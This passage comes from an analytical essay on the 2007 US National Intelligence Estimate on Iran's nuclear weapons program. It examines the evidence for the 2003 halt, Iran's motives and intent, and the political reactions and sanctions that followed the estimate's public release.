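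An official told Linzer and Warrick that the finished text cited more than 1,000 pieces of information, while Fingar counted almost 1,500 source notes. Both can be right if several notes cite the same report. For the same reason, the number of notes is better evidence of the drafters' diligence than of the strength of any one finding. Many of the notes must have concerned centrifuges, plutonium and politics, and those on the halt could have traced back to two or three sources or to a dozen.

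### Why the Energy Department and the NIC held back

Even after these checks, the agencies did not fully agree about how much had stopped. The NIC and the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, accepted that the known activities had stopped but had only moderate confidence that the entire program had. The key judgments attribute their doubt to intelligence gaps discussed in the secret part of the estimate.

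The NIC does not usually disagree with an estimate that it produced itself. Fingar, who chaired the council, told Porter that the dissent was his own and concerned whether the halt had "embraced all aspects of the program". He said, "I did not think we had enough specific information to have high confidence".

Confirming that a whole program has stopped is harder than confirming that part of it has. An officer can truthfully report that his office has closed without knowing about a small team still working at a university or in another ministry, especially in a secret project whose managers tell people only what they need to know. To rule out such a team, the agencies would have needed a complete list of the program's parts. They had taken almost four years to notice the halt, which was a good reason to doubt that they had such a list.

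The key judgments partly support the dissent. The footnote's definition of the program includes covert uranium work, and the agencies say in Judgment F only that this work "probably" halted. A whole program cannot be more certain to have stopped than one of its parts, so the estimate's flat opening statement that Tehran had halted its program claimed more than the agencies' own evidence allowed. The statement is easier to defend if it means that the government ordered a halt and work on the main project stopped. The Energy Department and the NIC wanted that limit made explicit, and judging by the published text, they had the better argument.

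Linzer and Warrick described the dissent differently, as moderate confidence that the efforts "remain on hold". That is a separate judgment, that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007, and every agency had only moderate confidence in it. It also calls for different evidence. An order given in 2003 shows little about what was happening in 2006, although a later complaint that the program had closed years before suggests that, as far as the speaker knew, it had not reopened.

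Within days of the estimate's release, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that had exposed Natanz in 2002, agreed that weapons research had stopped in 2003 but said that it had restarted in 2004. According to Iran Watch's summary, the group said that Iran's Supreme National Security Council shut the main research center, Lavisan-Shian, in August 2003, and that equipment went to a military compound elsewhere in the Lavisan district of Tehran. Radiation measuring devices reportedly went later to a university in Isfahan and a defense ministry hospital. The group wanted the Iranian government gone, which gave it a motive to make these claims, but it had been right about Natanz. If an officer at the closed center had not been told about the move, a sincere complaint from him would fit the group's account nearly as well as the agencies'.

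### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how strongly intercepted complaints could support the conclusion that the work had stopped. Nothing suggests that the agencies calculated this way.

Suppose an analyst considers three possibilities: all the weapons work stopped in 2003, the central project stopped while parts of the work continued elsewhere, or the work went on and Iran faked a halt. Before reading any intercepts, the analyst assigns these probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last is high because the analyst, like the agencies in 2005, already believes that Iran is determined to have a nuclear weapon.

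The analyst then estimates how likely the agencies would be to overhear private complaints about a stop order in each case. If the central project really closed, people who had worked on it would complain whether or not other parts survived, so the chance of overhearing them is 0.5 under both of the first two possibilities. If the halt was staged, the agencies would overhear such complaints only if Iran thought to fake them and did so convincingly, which the analyst puts at 0.05.

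Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence in that case, then divides each product by the sum of the three products, which is 0.275 here.

| What happened in 2003 | Starting probability | Chance of the complaints | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work stopped | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
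| Central project stopped, parts continued | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.55 |
| Halt was staged | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

The central project stopped in both of the first two cases, so the probability that it stopped rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The probability that everything stopped rises only from 0.2 to 0.36. An analyst with these numbers would tell the president that Iran had very likely shut its main weapons project but had probably not shut everything.

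The figure of 0.91 depends heavily on the judgment about deception. Suppose a Red Team persuades the analyst that Iran is good at deception, and that the chance of overhearing staged complaints is 0.25 instead of 0.05. The third product becomes 0.125, the sum becomes 0.375, and the probability that the central project stopped falls to about 0.67. If staged complaints were as likely as real ones, the intercepts would be worthless and the probability would return to 0.5. The months spent examining deception were justified because few other questions could have changed the main conclusion so much.

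A second intercepted complaint would raise the probability that the central project stopped from 0.91 to 0.99 if it were independent of the first. But a government that had faked one conversation would very likely fake others. If a second staged complaint were as likely as a second real one, the probability would stay at 0.91. A different kind of source, such as a diary that its owner never expected anyone to read, would be stronger evidence than another intercepted telephone call.

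No number of complaints would settle whether the halt was complete, because complaints are equally likely whether all the work stopped or only the central project did. The odds of a complete halt against a partial one would stay at two to three, so even if the analyst ruled out deception, the probability that all the work had stopped could not rise above 0.40. The analyst would need evidence that is more likely if the halt was complete, such as the text of an order listing every project to be closed, followed by signs that each had closed. Evidence six times as likely under a complete halt as under either of the other possibilities would raise the probability of a complete halt from 0.36 to 0.77.

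The example shows that the Energy Department and the NIC could agree with the other agencies that the intercepts were genuine and still doubt that the whole program had ended. The agencies' levels of confidence are not probabilities, and the example cannot show that high confidence in the halt was justified.

### Had there been a program to halt?

All three possibilities in the example assume that Iran had a weapons program in 2003, and no calculation can assign a probability to a possibility that the analyst has left out. Porter argues that the agencies similarly failed to consider that Iran might have had no program. He says they never had hard evidence of one, but assumed it existed in 2001, 2005 and the draft of June 2007, and then interpreted the intercepts as proof that it had ended.

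Porter attributes the assumption to the CIA's weapons analysts, who had reversed the burden of proof on Iraq. They told the presidential commission on the Iraq failure that, given Iraq's record of deception, only a well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that it was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Porter finds the same reversal in the work on Iran. From 1990, Western agencies intercepted telexes in which Sharif University in Tehran and the Physics Research Center, which had ties to the Defense Ministry, tried to buy ring magnets, vacuum equipment, a mass spectrometer and other goods usable in enrichment. Analysts took the telexes as evidence of a military program. In late 2007 and early 2008, Iran gave the IAEA documents showing that the center's head, also a professor at Sharif, had bought the items for the university's departments, and inspectors found the equipment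 in use there.

Porter's most serious charge concerns the laptop documents. They included computer models of what looked like a nuclear weapon inside the nose of a Shahab-3 missile, and records of high-explosive experiments that could be used for a detonation system. The Washington Post later reported that the documents had "formed the backbone" of the 2005 conclusions, and Fingar told Porter that they had made Iran's intentions "pretty clear". Porter says the documents came from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, the armed opposition group whose political wing is the National Council of Resistance. Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, told him that German intelligence officers doubted the man's reliability and were unhappy that Washington relied on him. Porter also takes technical errors in the missile drawings and in an outline of a uranium conversion process as signs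 of forgery.

If he is right about the laptop, one of the checks in 2007 was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The same officer's name appeared in both the documents and the intercepts, but a competent forger would use the names of real officers, so the match would show only that the man existed. The errors in the drawings are weaker evidence of forgery, because real engineers' working papers are full of mistakes too.

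Porter also notes that unnamed officials told reporters a good deal about where the intercepted information had come from but almost nothing about what the Iranians had said. He suspects that the Iranians' words were ambiguous, and he has a point, since neither newspaper quoted the speaker calling the program a weapons program. Fingar said that the officials feared losing access to the source, but the leaks about how they had obtained the information had already put that access at risk. He would not discuss the discrepancy. Outsiders would need the transcripts to tell whether the words were ambiguous.

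Porter's other inference is less convincing. He argues that if the intercepts had clearly referred to a government-run program, Fingar would have had no reason to doubt that all of it had stopped. But an officer can refer clearly to the program he worked on without knowing whether every part of it stopped, and that was the doubt Fingar stated.

In 2007, Porter's doubts about the earlier program would not have seemed unusual at the IAEA. An official close to the agency told The New York Times that it was striking to see the Americans state with certainty that Iran had once had a weapons program, because the IAEA had never formally concluded this.

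Later evidence weighs against Porter. Twelve years after the estimate, one of the people behind it wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the agencies had re-examined the intelligence several times, with newer information, and revalidated the key findings each time. The writer has a stake in the estimate, however, and gives no details. The archive that Israel seized in 2018 is stronger evidence, since it documents an organized weapons project before the halt. Porter and the estimate's drafters were both writing before anyone outside Iran had seen the archive. The drafters had to base their high confidence in the earlier program's existence on sources they have still not made public.

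## Inferring intent from the halt

The agencies had better evidence that the weapons work had stopped than of why it had stopped or what Iran's leaders would do next. They drew conclusions about all three, in an argument of five steps spread over Judgments A and E:

1. Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 (high confidence).
2. It did so mainly because of the international scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work (high confidence).
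3. Its leaders therefore weigh costs and benefits, and are not rushing to a weapon whatever the price (no confidence level).
4. They are therefore less determined to develop nuclear weapons than the agencies had judged since 2005, and may be easier to influence (none).
5. Some combination of threats and opportunities might therefore persuade them to extend the halt (none).

The agencies linked the last three steps to the earlier ones with "indicates" and "suggests". They used only "may" and "might" when describing how far outsiders could influence Iran, and wrote that it was difficult to specify what combination of threats and opportunities would work.

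### From the halt to its motive

An intercepted complaint from an officer who lost a project can show that the project closed, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because the officer may never have heard the leaders' reasons.

The agencies made a single high-confidence judgment that pressure led Iran to halt its nuclear weapons work, suspend declared enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. That motive is hardly in doubt for the two public decisions, since Iran announced them to three European ministers ten days before an IAEA deadline. The halt was secret, and the only published reason for giving it the same motive is that it happened at about the same time. In one bullet under Judgment A, the agencies wrote that Iran "probably" halted the program because of pressure. Under Judgment E, they dropped the "probably" and used the firmer claim to support the third step of their argument.

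Fingar later told Porter that the new intelligence should have prompted "a real deep rethink of intentions", but that the team never did one. The weeks spent on possible deception had left too little time before the deadline promised to Congress. He had expected the team to analyze several questions, including "Was it related to Saddam?" If the analysts had not worked through that question, it is hard to see how they could have had high confidence that something else was the main cause.

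Treverton argues that the estimate's drafters confused puzzles with mysteries. A puzzle, such as whether the weapons work had stopped, can be solved with better information. How Iran would respond to future threats and offers is a mystery, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. In his view, the drafters solved the puzzle and then inferred an answer to the mystery from its answer.

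Certainty also falls at each step of the inference. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure of the halt, 80 percent sure that pressure was the main cause of any halt, and 80 percent sure that a halt caused mainly by pressure would indicate weaker determination. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 61 percent confidence that all three claims are true. Iran's leaders might still have been less determined for some other reason, but this argument would not show that.

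The third step is also less informative than it seems. Kissinger objected that a government can weigh costs and benefits and still choose to rush to a weapon, depending on what it counts as a cost. The halt rules out only a government that would build the bomb regardless of the consequences. The agencies had come close to describing Iran that way in 2005, when they called it determined to have nuclear weapons "despite its international obligations and international pressure". Squassoni asked whether they had been assuming a "crash" program. If they had, "less determined" is a modest correction, and Iran could still be quite determined to have nuclear weapons.

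### A goal, an order and a hedge

Iran's "intent" could mean a long-term goal of having a weapon, an order currently in force, or a decision to hedge by developing the ability to make a weapon while putting off the choice to make one. The halt is good evidence about orders, since military bodies working under government direction were unlikely to stop without one. But it shows only that the government gave the order to stop in 2003, and the agencies were less sure that the order still held in mid-2007.

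The halt is much weaker evidence of Iran's long-term goal, because a government would stop the work if it no longer wanted a weapon or if it still wanted one but feared discovery. The agencies relied on other evidence to assess that goal. They judged with moderate confidence that Iran's leaders would be hard to dissuade from eventually developing nuclear weapons, because many of them probably linked such weapons to national security and because Iran had worked on them since at least the late 1980s.

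Iran's combination of halted weapons work and continued enrichment fits hedging well. *Diving Deep, Unearthing a Surprise* (Baker and Linzer, 2007) reports that two Iranian leaders, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani and Hassan Rouhani, described something similar to American visitors at a dinner in Tehran in 2005. They said that Iran had stopped its weapons research because it needed only to show that it could build a bomb. Once Iran could enrich uranium, Rafsanjani said, "Our neighbors will be able to draw the proper conclusions." Their account matches what the agencies found two years later, but it is not conclusive, because the two men had an interest in making Iran look both restrained and formidable.

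Paul Pillar, an intelligence analyst who worked on the 2001 and 2005 estimates, argued for hedging in both. He told Porter that the CIA's weapons specialists had little patience with the idea that Iran had yet to decide whether to build a nuclear weapon. He recalled them saying, "They've already decided!" Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish a government that has postponed the decision from one that has decided to build a weapon and is waiting for uranium.

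These distinctions explain how the agencies could call Iran "less determined" and also write that they did not know whether it currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. "Less determined" is relative to the agencies' own view in 2005. An analyst who lowers a probability from 90 percent to 50 percent has learned something and is less certain than before. Iran may also not have had a settled intention, since Baker and Linzer's sources said the Iranians whose communications were intercepted argued about whether the program would ever restart. At a Brookings Institution seminar, published as *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate and Intelligence Assessment Capabilities* (2007), Pillar said that Iran's choice would depend on decisions it had not yet made, and that American policy would influence many of them.

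Judgment E is consistent for a similar reason. The agencies thought the right incentives might persuade Iran to extend the halt, which meant leaving an order in place, but that it would be hard to persuade it to abandon the goal of having weapons for good. They added that only a political decision to abandon that goal would plausibly keep Iran from eventually getting a weapon, and that such a decision is "inherently reversible". Iran would still have its scientists and factories, and a later leader could put them back to work.

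President Bush read the estimate pessimistically, calling it "a warning signal" because Iran could restart the program, according to a column in the Los Angeles Times (2007). Fingar, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009), said the agencies had meant to tell policymakers that they had little time but appeared to have a diplomatic option. Both readings are compatible with the text, but it is not compatible with inferring from the halt that Iran no longer wanted a weapon, which Squassoni called a "cognitive leap".

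### Khamenei's religious ruling

Porter thinks a fuller study of motives would have led the analysts to consider Islamic law. During the war with Iraq in the 1980s, Ayatollah Khomeini issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against chemical weapons. Porter credits it with keeping Iran from making or using them through nearly eight years of Iraqi chemical attacks. Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, took a similar position on nuclear weapons. In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that he had issued a fatwa forbidding their production, stockpiling and use, but the key judgments do not mention this fatwa.

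People who treat the ruling as evidence of Iran's intent note that Khamenei had the final say on nuclear policy and repeated his position in public for years. Reversing it would have somewhat damaged the credibility of a government that claims religious authority. Skeptics reply that Iran never published an original text of the ruling, and that a 2010 message from Khamenei explicitly forbade using nuclear weapons but didn't explicitly forbid making them. Shia jurists can also revise their rulings when circumstances change. Khomeini held in 1988 that the Islamic state could set aside even basic religious duties if its interests required it.

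The chemical weapons precedent is weaker than Porter suggests. In 1998 Iran told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that it had developed a chemical weapons capability late in the Iran-Iraq War but kept to a policy of not using it. If that is true, religious objections may have stopped Iran from using chemical weapons but not from preparing to, which is close to hedging.

The agencies had high confidence that Iran's military was working on nuclear weapons until fall 2003, when Khamenei had been supreme leader for 14 years. Either he had not yet forbidden such work or his prohibition did not stop it. Some accounts date an oral version of his fatwa against nuclear weapons to October 2003. If so, the fatwa may have been the public justification for the halt, and it would add little independent evidence about what Iran's leaders wanted.

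Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons makes it somewhat less likely that he ordered a bomb after 2003. It is weak evidence about Iran's long-term goal, especially since it depended on his authority, and his office passed to a successor in 2026. The ruling also does not forbid enriching uranium, so Iran could obey it fully and still keep the option of building a bomb later.

### Did the invasion of Iraq cause the halt?

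Kissinger offered a simpler explanation of the halt. By 2003 American forces had occupied Afghanistan and were invading Iraq, both neighbors of Iran, and Washington had justified the Iraq war as necessary to remove weapons of mass destruction. He thought Iran's leaders might well have concluded that restraint was "imperative". Phillips agreed, arguing that Iran faced little other serious pressure that year. He cited Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, who reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he had given up his own weapons programs because he feared an American attack.

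Kissinger wrongly dated both the halt and the suspension of enrichment to February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. The agencies dated the halt to that autumn, and the suspension began in November. One might expect a government frightened by the invasion to have stopped in the spring, when Baghdad fell. The autumn date fits the IAEA's deadline better. Baker and Linzer report that the laptop obtained in 2004 held no new drawings from after February 2003. This points to an earlier halt, but February could also be when the person who copied the files lost access to them.

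Phillips also understates the other pressures, several of which Michael Goodman and Wyn Bowen describe in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Inspectors were getting close to the weapons work. In September 2003 they learned that Iranian scientists had irradiated bismuth, which produces polonium-210, a material that can be used in a bomb's neutron source. In October Iran gave the IAEA a list of workshops that had made centrifuge parts, most of which belonged to military industrial organizations. The European Union, whose trade with Iran was worth about $15.4 billion in 2001, made a trade agreement conditional on settling the nuclear issue, and Japan tied talks on oil investment to the Additional Protocol.

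The invasion could also have affected Iran by removing one reason for its weapons program, the threat from Saddam Hussein. Goodman and Bowen note that Iran had restarted the program in the mid-1980s partly to deter him, when he was using chemical weapons against its troops. Common Dreams' *US Intelligence Review Directly Contradicts Bush's Line On Iran* (2007) instead links the halt to Iran's decision to negotiate with the Europeans about its own security as well as its nuclear work.

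Each explanation implies something different about how long the halt would last:

| Main cause | What would end the halt | What to expect by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that inspectors would find the weapons work | Less access for inspectors, or a safer hiding place | Declared enrichment may resume, but weapons work stays stopped |
| Fear of an American attack | US forces tied down elsewhere | Both resume as the threat fades |
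| Saddam's overthrow | A new enemy of the same kind | Weapons work stays stopped |
| Hopes for a deal with Europe | Failure of the talks | Both may resume |

By mid-2007 Iran was enriching uranium again but, in the agencies' judgment, had not restarted the weapons work. That counts against fear of attack as the whole explanation for the halt, because the American army was struggling in Iraq by then. Kissinger accounted for this by suggesting that by the fall of 2005 Iran felt free to pursue a weapon again but thought another covert program too dangerous because its earlier secret work had leaked. On his account, Iran would enrich openly and add the warhead once it had the material. This explanation fits the facts up to 2007, but only because it relies on the fear of exposure that the agencies had emphasized.

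Exposure and the invasion may also have worked together. An IAEA deadline is more frightening when the country demanding action has just invaded a neighbor, and the phrase "scrutiny and pressure" is broad enough to include a military threat. The published evidence makes exposure a plausible main cause but does not justify high confidence that it mattered more than the invasion. Minutes in the archive seized in 2018 later added some evidence on motive.

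The ranking matters for policy because continued inspections might sustain a halt caused by exposure, while a halt caused by fear of attack was likely to weaken with the threat. John McCreary and Richard Posner, whom Treverton quotes, asked in 2008 how Iran would act with American forces "bogged down" in two wars and a president near the end of his term. Senior US officials were still endorsing the estimate's main conclusions in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010). Their endorsement is evidence against an early restart if the agencies would have noticed one.

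### How soon would a restart be noticed?

Critics doubted that US intelligence agencies would quickly detect a restart. The agencies had taken almost four years to learn of the halt, and Treverton writes that the NIC itself was not sure it would detect a restart quickly. A delay of almost four years would be much longer than the six months to a year that analysts allowed for weaponization.

The delay in detecting the halt is an imperfect guide to how quickly the agencies would detect a restart. A halt produces little to observe, while a restart requires people, equipment and experiments. The agencies had also not been looking as hard as they could. Baker and Linzer report that the agencies had obtained nothing new on the warhead project for three years when, in mid-2007, the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency directed "vast manpower and technology" at Iranians who might have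 worked on it. The intercepts followed, and if the agencies kept up that effort, they might notice a restart much sooner than they had noticed the halt.

Iran would have learned from being caught. It could use fewer people and keep them off the telephone, and calculations or small explosive tests are easy to hide. Squassoni notes that analysts don't count missing information on weaponization as an intelligence gap, because it is so hard to get. The lack of detected weapons work after 2007 was therefore only modest evidence that the work remained stopped.

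Israel relied less on judgments of intent. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) explains that Israel's worst-case planning focuses on capabilities because intentions "can only be guessed". This protects against failing to detect that Iran has restarted weapons work, but a country's capabilities alone don't show whether it plans to build a bomb. Squassoni gives Japan as an example of a state with the means but no such intention.

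For Washington, monitoring uranium was a more practical source of warning than monitoring warhead research, because Iran could not build a bomb without uranium even if it restarted the research undetected. Inspectors at Natanz could see whether Iran was enriching beyond reactor grade, but they could not warn of enrichment at a hidden plant.

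## Releasing the finding and the political dispute

The agencies wrote the key judgments for senior officials who already knew the subject, and until the final weekend they did not expect anyone else to read them. On 24 October 2007 Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told his workforce in a memo that key judgments "should not be declassified". Aftergood (2007) quoted his reasons in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). McConnell feared that analysts who expected publication would judge less boldly or change how they described events. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, because such an analyst would wonder how each sentence might read in The New York Times. Michael Tanji, an intelligence veteran who had worked on several estimates, replied that analysts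 did not consider public opinion.

As FAS pointed out, the new policy conflicted with Congress's request for an unclassified summary of the Iran judgments.

### From approval to publication in six days

When the heads of the agencies met on 27 November, they decided to keep the estimate and its key judgments secret before they reviewed the text. They therefore had little reason to consider how newspaper readers would interpret the opening sentence. They put the halt in weapons work first because their new analytic standards required them to flag changed judgments, and this one had changed the most.

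Vice President Dick Cheney, Stephen Hadley and other senior officials had seen the preliminary findings the week before. Intelligence officials briefed Bush on 28 November. According to Treverton, Congress received the estimate on Saturday, 1 December, though Hadley told reporters on Monday that the committees had received it that morning. Over the weekend Bush set aside McConnell's policy and decided to publish.

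Fingar saw two motives for the decision to publish. The United States had used its earlier assessments to persuade other governments to act against Iran, so he thought it owed them a correction. The administration also expected a leak and wanted to publish first. Bush wrote that he disliked the idea of publishing but hoped to "shape the news stories with the facts", and Cheney told Politico two days after the release that "Everything leaks." Fingar later wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the agencies had not wanted the release, but that he found it hard to disagree with the argument about correcting the record.

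The White House could choose whether to publish the text but could hardly change it. McConnell prepared a public version with changes that Hadley compared to replacing "happy" with "glad". Hadley told Treverton that he could not rewrite it himself, because members of Congress would compare the two versions and accuse the administration of manipulation. They had good reason to be suspicious, because much of the later controversy over Iraq's weapons concerned a separate public paper that the government had issued in 2002. Even if Congress received the estimate only on Monday, as Hadley said, it was still going to get the text that the agency heads had approved.

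McConnell was traveling on the day of the release, so his deputy, Donald Kerr, briefed the press with Hayden, Fingar and Van Diepen. Fingar had expected them to emphasize that Iran had run a secret weapons program and lied about it, and that the forecast for its uranium enrichment had not changed.

### Reactions in Washington

In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007), Hadley told reporters later that afternoon that the estimate was "good news" on balance. He said it confirmed that the administration had been right to worry about an Iranian weapons program and showed that pressure could work. He explained that weapons-grade uranium was the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and that Iran was still learning to make it. He therefore wanted more sanctions and an offer to negotiate.

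Reporters asked how the government had been wrong for two years. Hadley denied that it had been, saying that Iran really had run a weapons program. His answer was incomplete, because as late as July 2007 Fingar had told Congress that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and the agencies now believed that the weapons work had stopped more than three years before that testimony.

Reporters also asked why Bush had talked about World War III in October. Hadley replied that the president had described the threat as the agencies then described it. He said the agencies had told Bush that they had new information and needed time to assess it, but had not asked him to change his statements. Hadley could not say whether Bush had heard this before or after his remark. Fingar later recalled that some senior officials in the administration and Congress had learned weeks before the estimate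 was finished that the judgment on weaponization might change. Bush was entitled to rely on the official assessment until the agencies replaced it, but if he already knew it was under review, he had a reason to speak more cautiously.

Democrats in Congress thought the estimate showed that the administration had exaggerated the threat. In a statement from the National Security Subcommittee (2007), its chairman, Representative John Tierney, said the agencies' assessment did not support the administration's "overheated rhetoric". He cited both the halt and the years Iran would need to produce enough material for a weapon. Senator John Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, focused more on what the estimate showed about the agencies. In *Chairman Rockefeller Statement on Iran NIE Key Judgments* (2007), he welcomed their willingness to contradict their own earlier views and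 those of senior officials.

Bush did not openly reject the estimate, but he kept his own view of Iran's aims. In January 2008 he told Fox News that the analysts were "very sincere" and added, "I believe they want a weapon", according to NPR's *Iran NIE Reopens Intelligence Debate* (2008). His claim went further than the estimate, in which the agencies had written that they did not know Iran's current intentions, but their findings did not rule it out. In his memoir he wondered whether the agencies had underestimated the threat because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq.

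John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, thought the agencies had either overstepped their role by using the first sentence to weaken a forceful policy toward Iran or been careless in not foreseeing its effect. He also asked why the halt came first if it was not the most important point. The analytic standards explain the order but do not address his charge of carelessness. Treverton, who calls Bolton's critique overheated but "not wrong", finds it hard to believe that the drafters did not anticipate how Congress would react, even to a secret text.

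### Reactions abroad

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, immediately called the estimate a "great victory" for his country. He overlooked the agencies' high-confidence judgment that Iran had been secretly developing nuclear weapons until 2003. A few days later, his Foreign Ministry denied that Iran had done so.

Ahmadinejad celebrated the estimate's conclusion, but Israel's government disagreed with it. According to Iran Watch, a spokesman for Prime Minister Ehud Olmert argued that only a weapon could explain how much Iran was investing in its nuclear program. Defense Minister Ehud Barak accepted that Iran might have stopped its military program in 2003 but said Israel believed it had since continued. Barak was therefore disputing the agencies' judgment that Iran had not restarted the work, in which they had only moderate confidence. Olmert's spokesman inferred intent from the scale of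 the program, an argument that did not depend on whether warhead work was under way.

The British and French governments did not change course. According to Iran Watch's *Briefing From the Prime Minister's Spokesperson on the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate* (2007), the British prime minister's spokesman said the findings confirmed that the government had been right to worry and that sanctions had had some effect. Hadley made almost exactly the same argument. One IAEA official told the Los Angeles Times that the estimate "basically validates" what the agency had been reporting, while another, whom Phillips quotes from The New York Times, said the IAEA was more skeptical of Iran than the Americans were.

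### Did the authors mean to block a war?

Some critics suspected that the estimate was meant to prevent an attack on Iran. Paul Pillar, who had worked on earlier estimates, told NPR that officials blamed for the Iraq war might have shaped this one to "take this military option off the table". He called this one consequence of vilifying the intelligence agencies. Pillar was speculating, but a long-time aide to Cheney was more certain, telling The Wall Street Journal anonymously that the people behind the estimate "knew how to pull the rug out from under us". Bolton argued that several of the officials involved were not intelligence professionals but had come from the State Department. He said they had taken a fairly benign view of Iran's nuclear intentions five or six years earlier and were now presenting that view as intelligence.

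Bolton's description does not fit Fingar well, because Fingar had headed the State Department's intelligence bureau. Fingar also told an audience in February 2008 that he was not the estimate's principal author. Hayden, the CIA director, recalled that the former Pentagon official Douglas Feith and several others had told him in person that Fingar and Van Diepen were to blame. Hayden answered that both men had stood up to his questioning. Kerr (2007) defended the analysts' objectivity in a public reply on 8 December, *Iran NIE Example of Solid Analytic Tradecraft*.

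The drafting history is better evidence than these assurances. Officials trying to prevent a war would hardly have prepared the June draft, which repeated the 2005 judgment. The draft changed only after new intelligence arrived, and the agency heads, including those of military intelligence agencies, then approved the finding.

The decision to keep the estimate secret also counts against the charge, but less strongly. In an interview published as Fingar and Bruno's *Fingar*, Fingar said his office would have framed the judgments differently if it had thought "for a minute" that the government would release them. But a secret estimate can influence a debate about war if members of Congress read it, and anyone in Washington could have expected a leak.

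Phillips had a better argument when he objected that the agencies had strayed from intelligence into policy by writing that only an Iranian political decision could plausibly keep Iran from eventually getting a weapon. That judgment implies that bombing would only delay Iran, although the published text contains no analysis of an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), an estimate can properly describe the likely effects of a policy approach. The agencies were therefore entitled to reach this conclusion, but they gave public readers no way to check it. Fingar did not help his case when he later said the intended message was that policymakers seemed to have a "diplomatic or non-military option", a phrase quoted on the blog emptywheel (2009), because this sounds like advice even if it follows from the evidence.

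Intelligence officials told NPR that their critics had attacked the presentation of the finding, not the evidence. Some foreign officials did doubt the evidence, but most of the American dispute was about presentation. The published record gives no good reason to think that analysts invented or distorted the finding to stop a war, but it does show that they paid too little attention to how people would use it.

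### Sanctions after the release

Bush believed that the release had damaged his diplomacy. He wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. He quoted the journalist David Sanger on the paradox that the government had relieved the pressure on Iran by publishing the agencies' conclusion that pressure had stopped its weapons work. Phillips thought that Britain and France had held firm but that Russia and China now had more room to weaken any new measures.

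The UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions in December 2006 and again in March 2007. It adopted a third round on 3 March 2008, exactly three months after the estimate's release, by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining. More than eight of the eleven months between the second and third rounds came before the release, so the release cannot explain most of that delay.

The third round of sanctions was fairly modest. The Council added people and companies to its lists for travel restrictions and asset freezes, and asked governments to watch Iranian banks more closely. Russia and China might have accepted stronger sanctions if the United States had not just announced that the weapons work had stopped. But they had also resisted stronger sanctions before the estimate, so the vote alone cannot show whether the estimate changed the outcome.

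The next round of sanctions came more than two years later, on 9 June 2010, when the Security Council voted 12 to 2 to ban sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and tighten financial restrictions. Russia and China voted in favor, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. American intelligence officials still stood by the 2007 finding, so governments could accept it and also impose much harsher sanctions.

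A loss of momentum could partly explain the long gap, but so could other events. The war in Georgia in August 2008 damaged relations between Washington and Moscow, and in 2009 President Barack Obama tried direct diplomacy with Iran first. By 2010 governments had new reasons to act, including the exposure of a second enrichment plant and Iran's decision to enrich to nearly 20 percent. The release probably made sanctions somewhat harder to negotiate in the first months of 2008, but it did not end the pressure on Iran.

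### Was there a war to prevent?

Other writers credited the estimate with the effect Bolton complained of. Common Dreams' *How an Iran War Was Averted* (2016) says that it played "a key role in preventing an unnecessary war" that Bush and Cheney were planning for 2008, and that Bush "pretty much admits this" in his memoir, *Decision Points*.

Bush's memoir supports a weaker claim, that the estimate made a strike harder to justify. He wrote that he had asked the Pentagon to study what a strike would require, and that after the estimate he could not have explained to the public why he was bombing a country whose weapons program his own agencies considered inactive. But he also gave other reasons for holding back, including doubts that a strike would work and fear of its effects on Iraq. Governments study military options they never use, and nobody has published an order or a timetable for an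 attack in 2008.

Bolton, who favored a harder line, did not think an attack was close. On the day of the release he told the Los Angeles Times that there wasn't "any debate" left within the administration, because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who preferred diplomacy, had "fundamentally won". He called the estimate convenient for what the administration was already doing. The estimate made an attack much harder to justify, but the evidence does not show that it stopped one Bush had decided on.

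### What Treverton and Hadley would have changed

After the dispute, McConnell wanted to avoid publishing key judgments, but he told his staff to write every set with its full context in case someone published them anyway. Fingar also hoped that future estimates would stay secret. Treverton considers secrecy unrealistic because members of Congress now request estimates and regard them as the government's official position. He advises drafters to assume that key judgments will become public. If the 2007 judgments had leaked while the rest of the estimate was still classified, officials would have found it even harder to explain what they meant.

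Treverton's advice is open to the objection that McConnell raised in October. An analyst who imagines a hostile reader may add context, but may also soften an unwelcome conclusion. Treverton insists that he wants only the added context. One way to separate the two tasks is to have one group settle the findings and another write the summary. The NIC did something similar for a time in the 1990s, when its vice chairman and a small staff wrote a "president's summary" without the usual coordination. They promised to stay faithful to the estimate but did not have to follow its structure. If the estimate were disputed, critics could accuse such a small group of slanting the most widely read pages.

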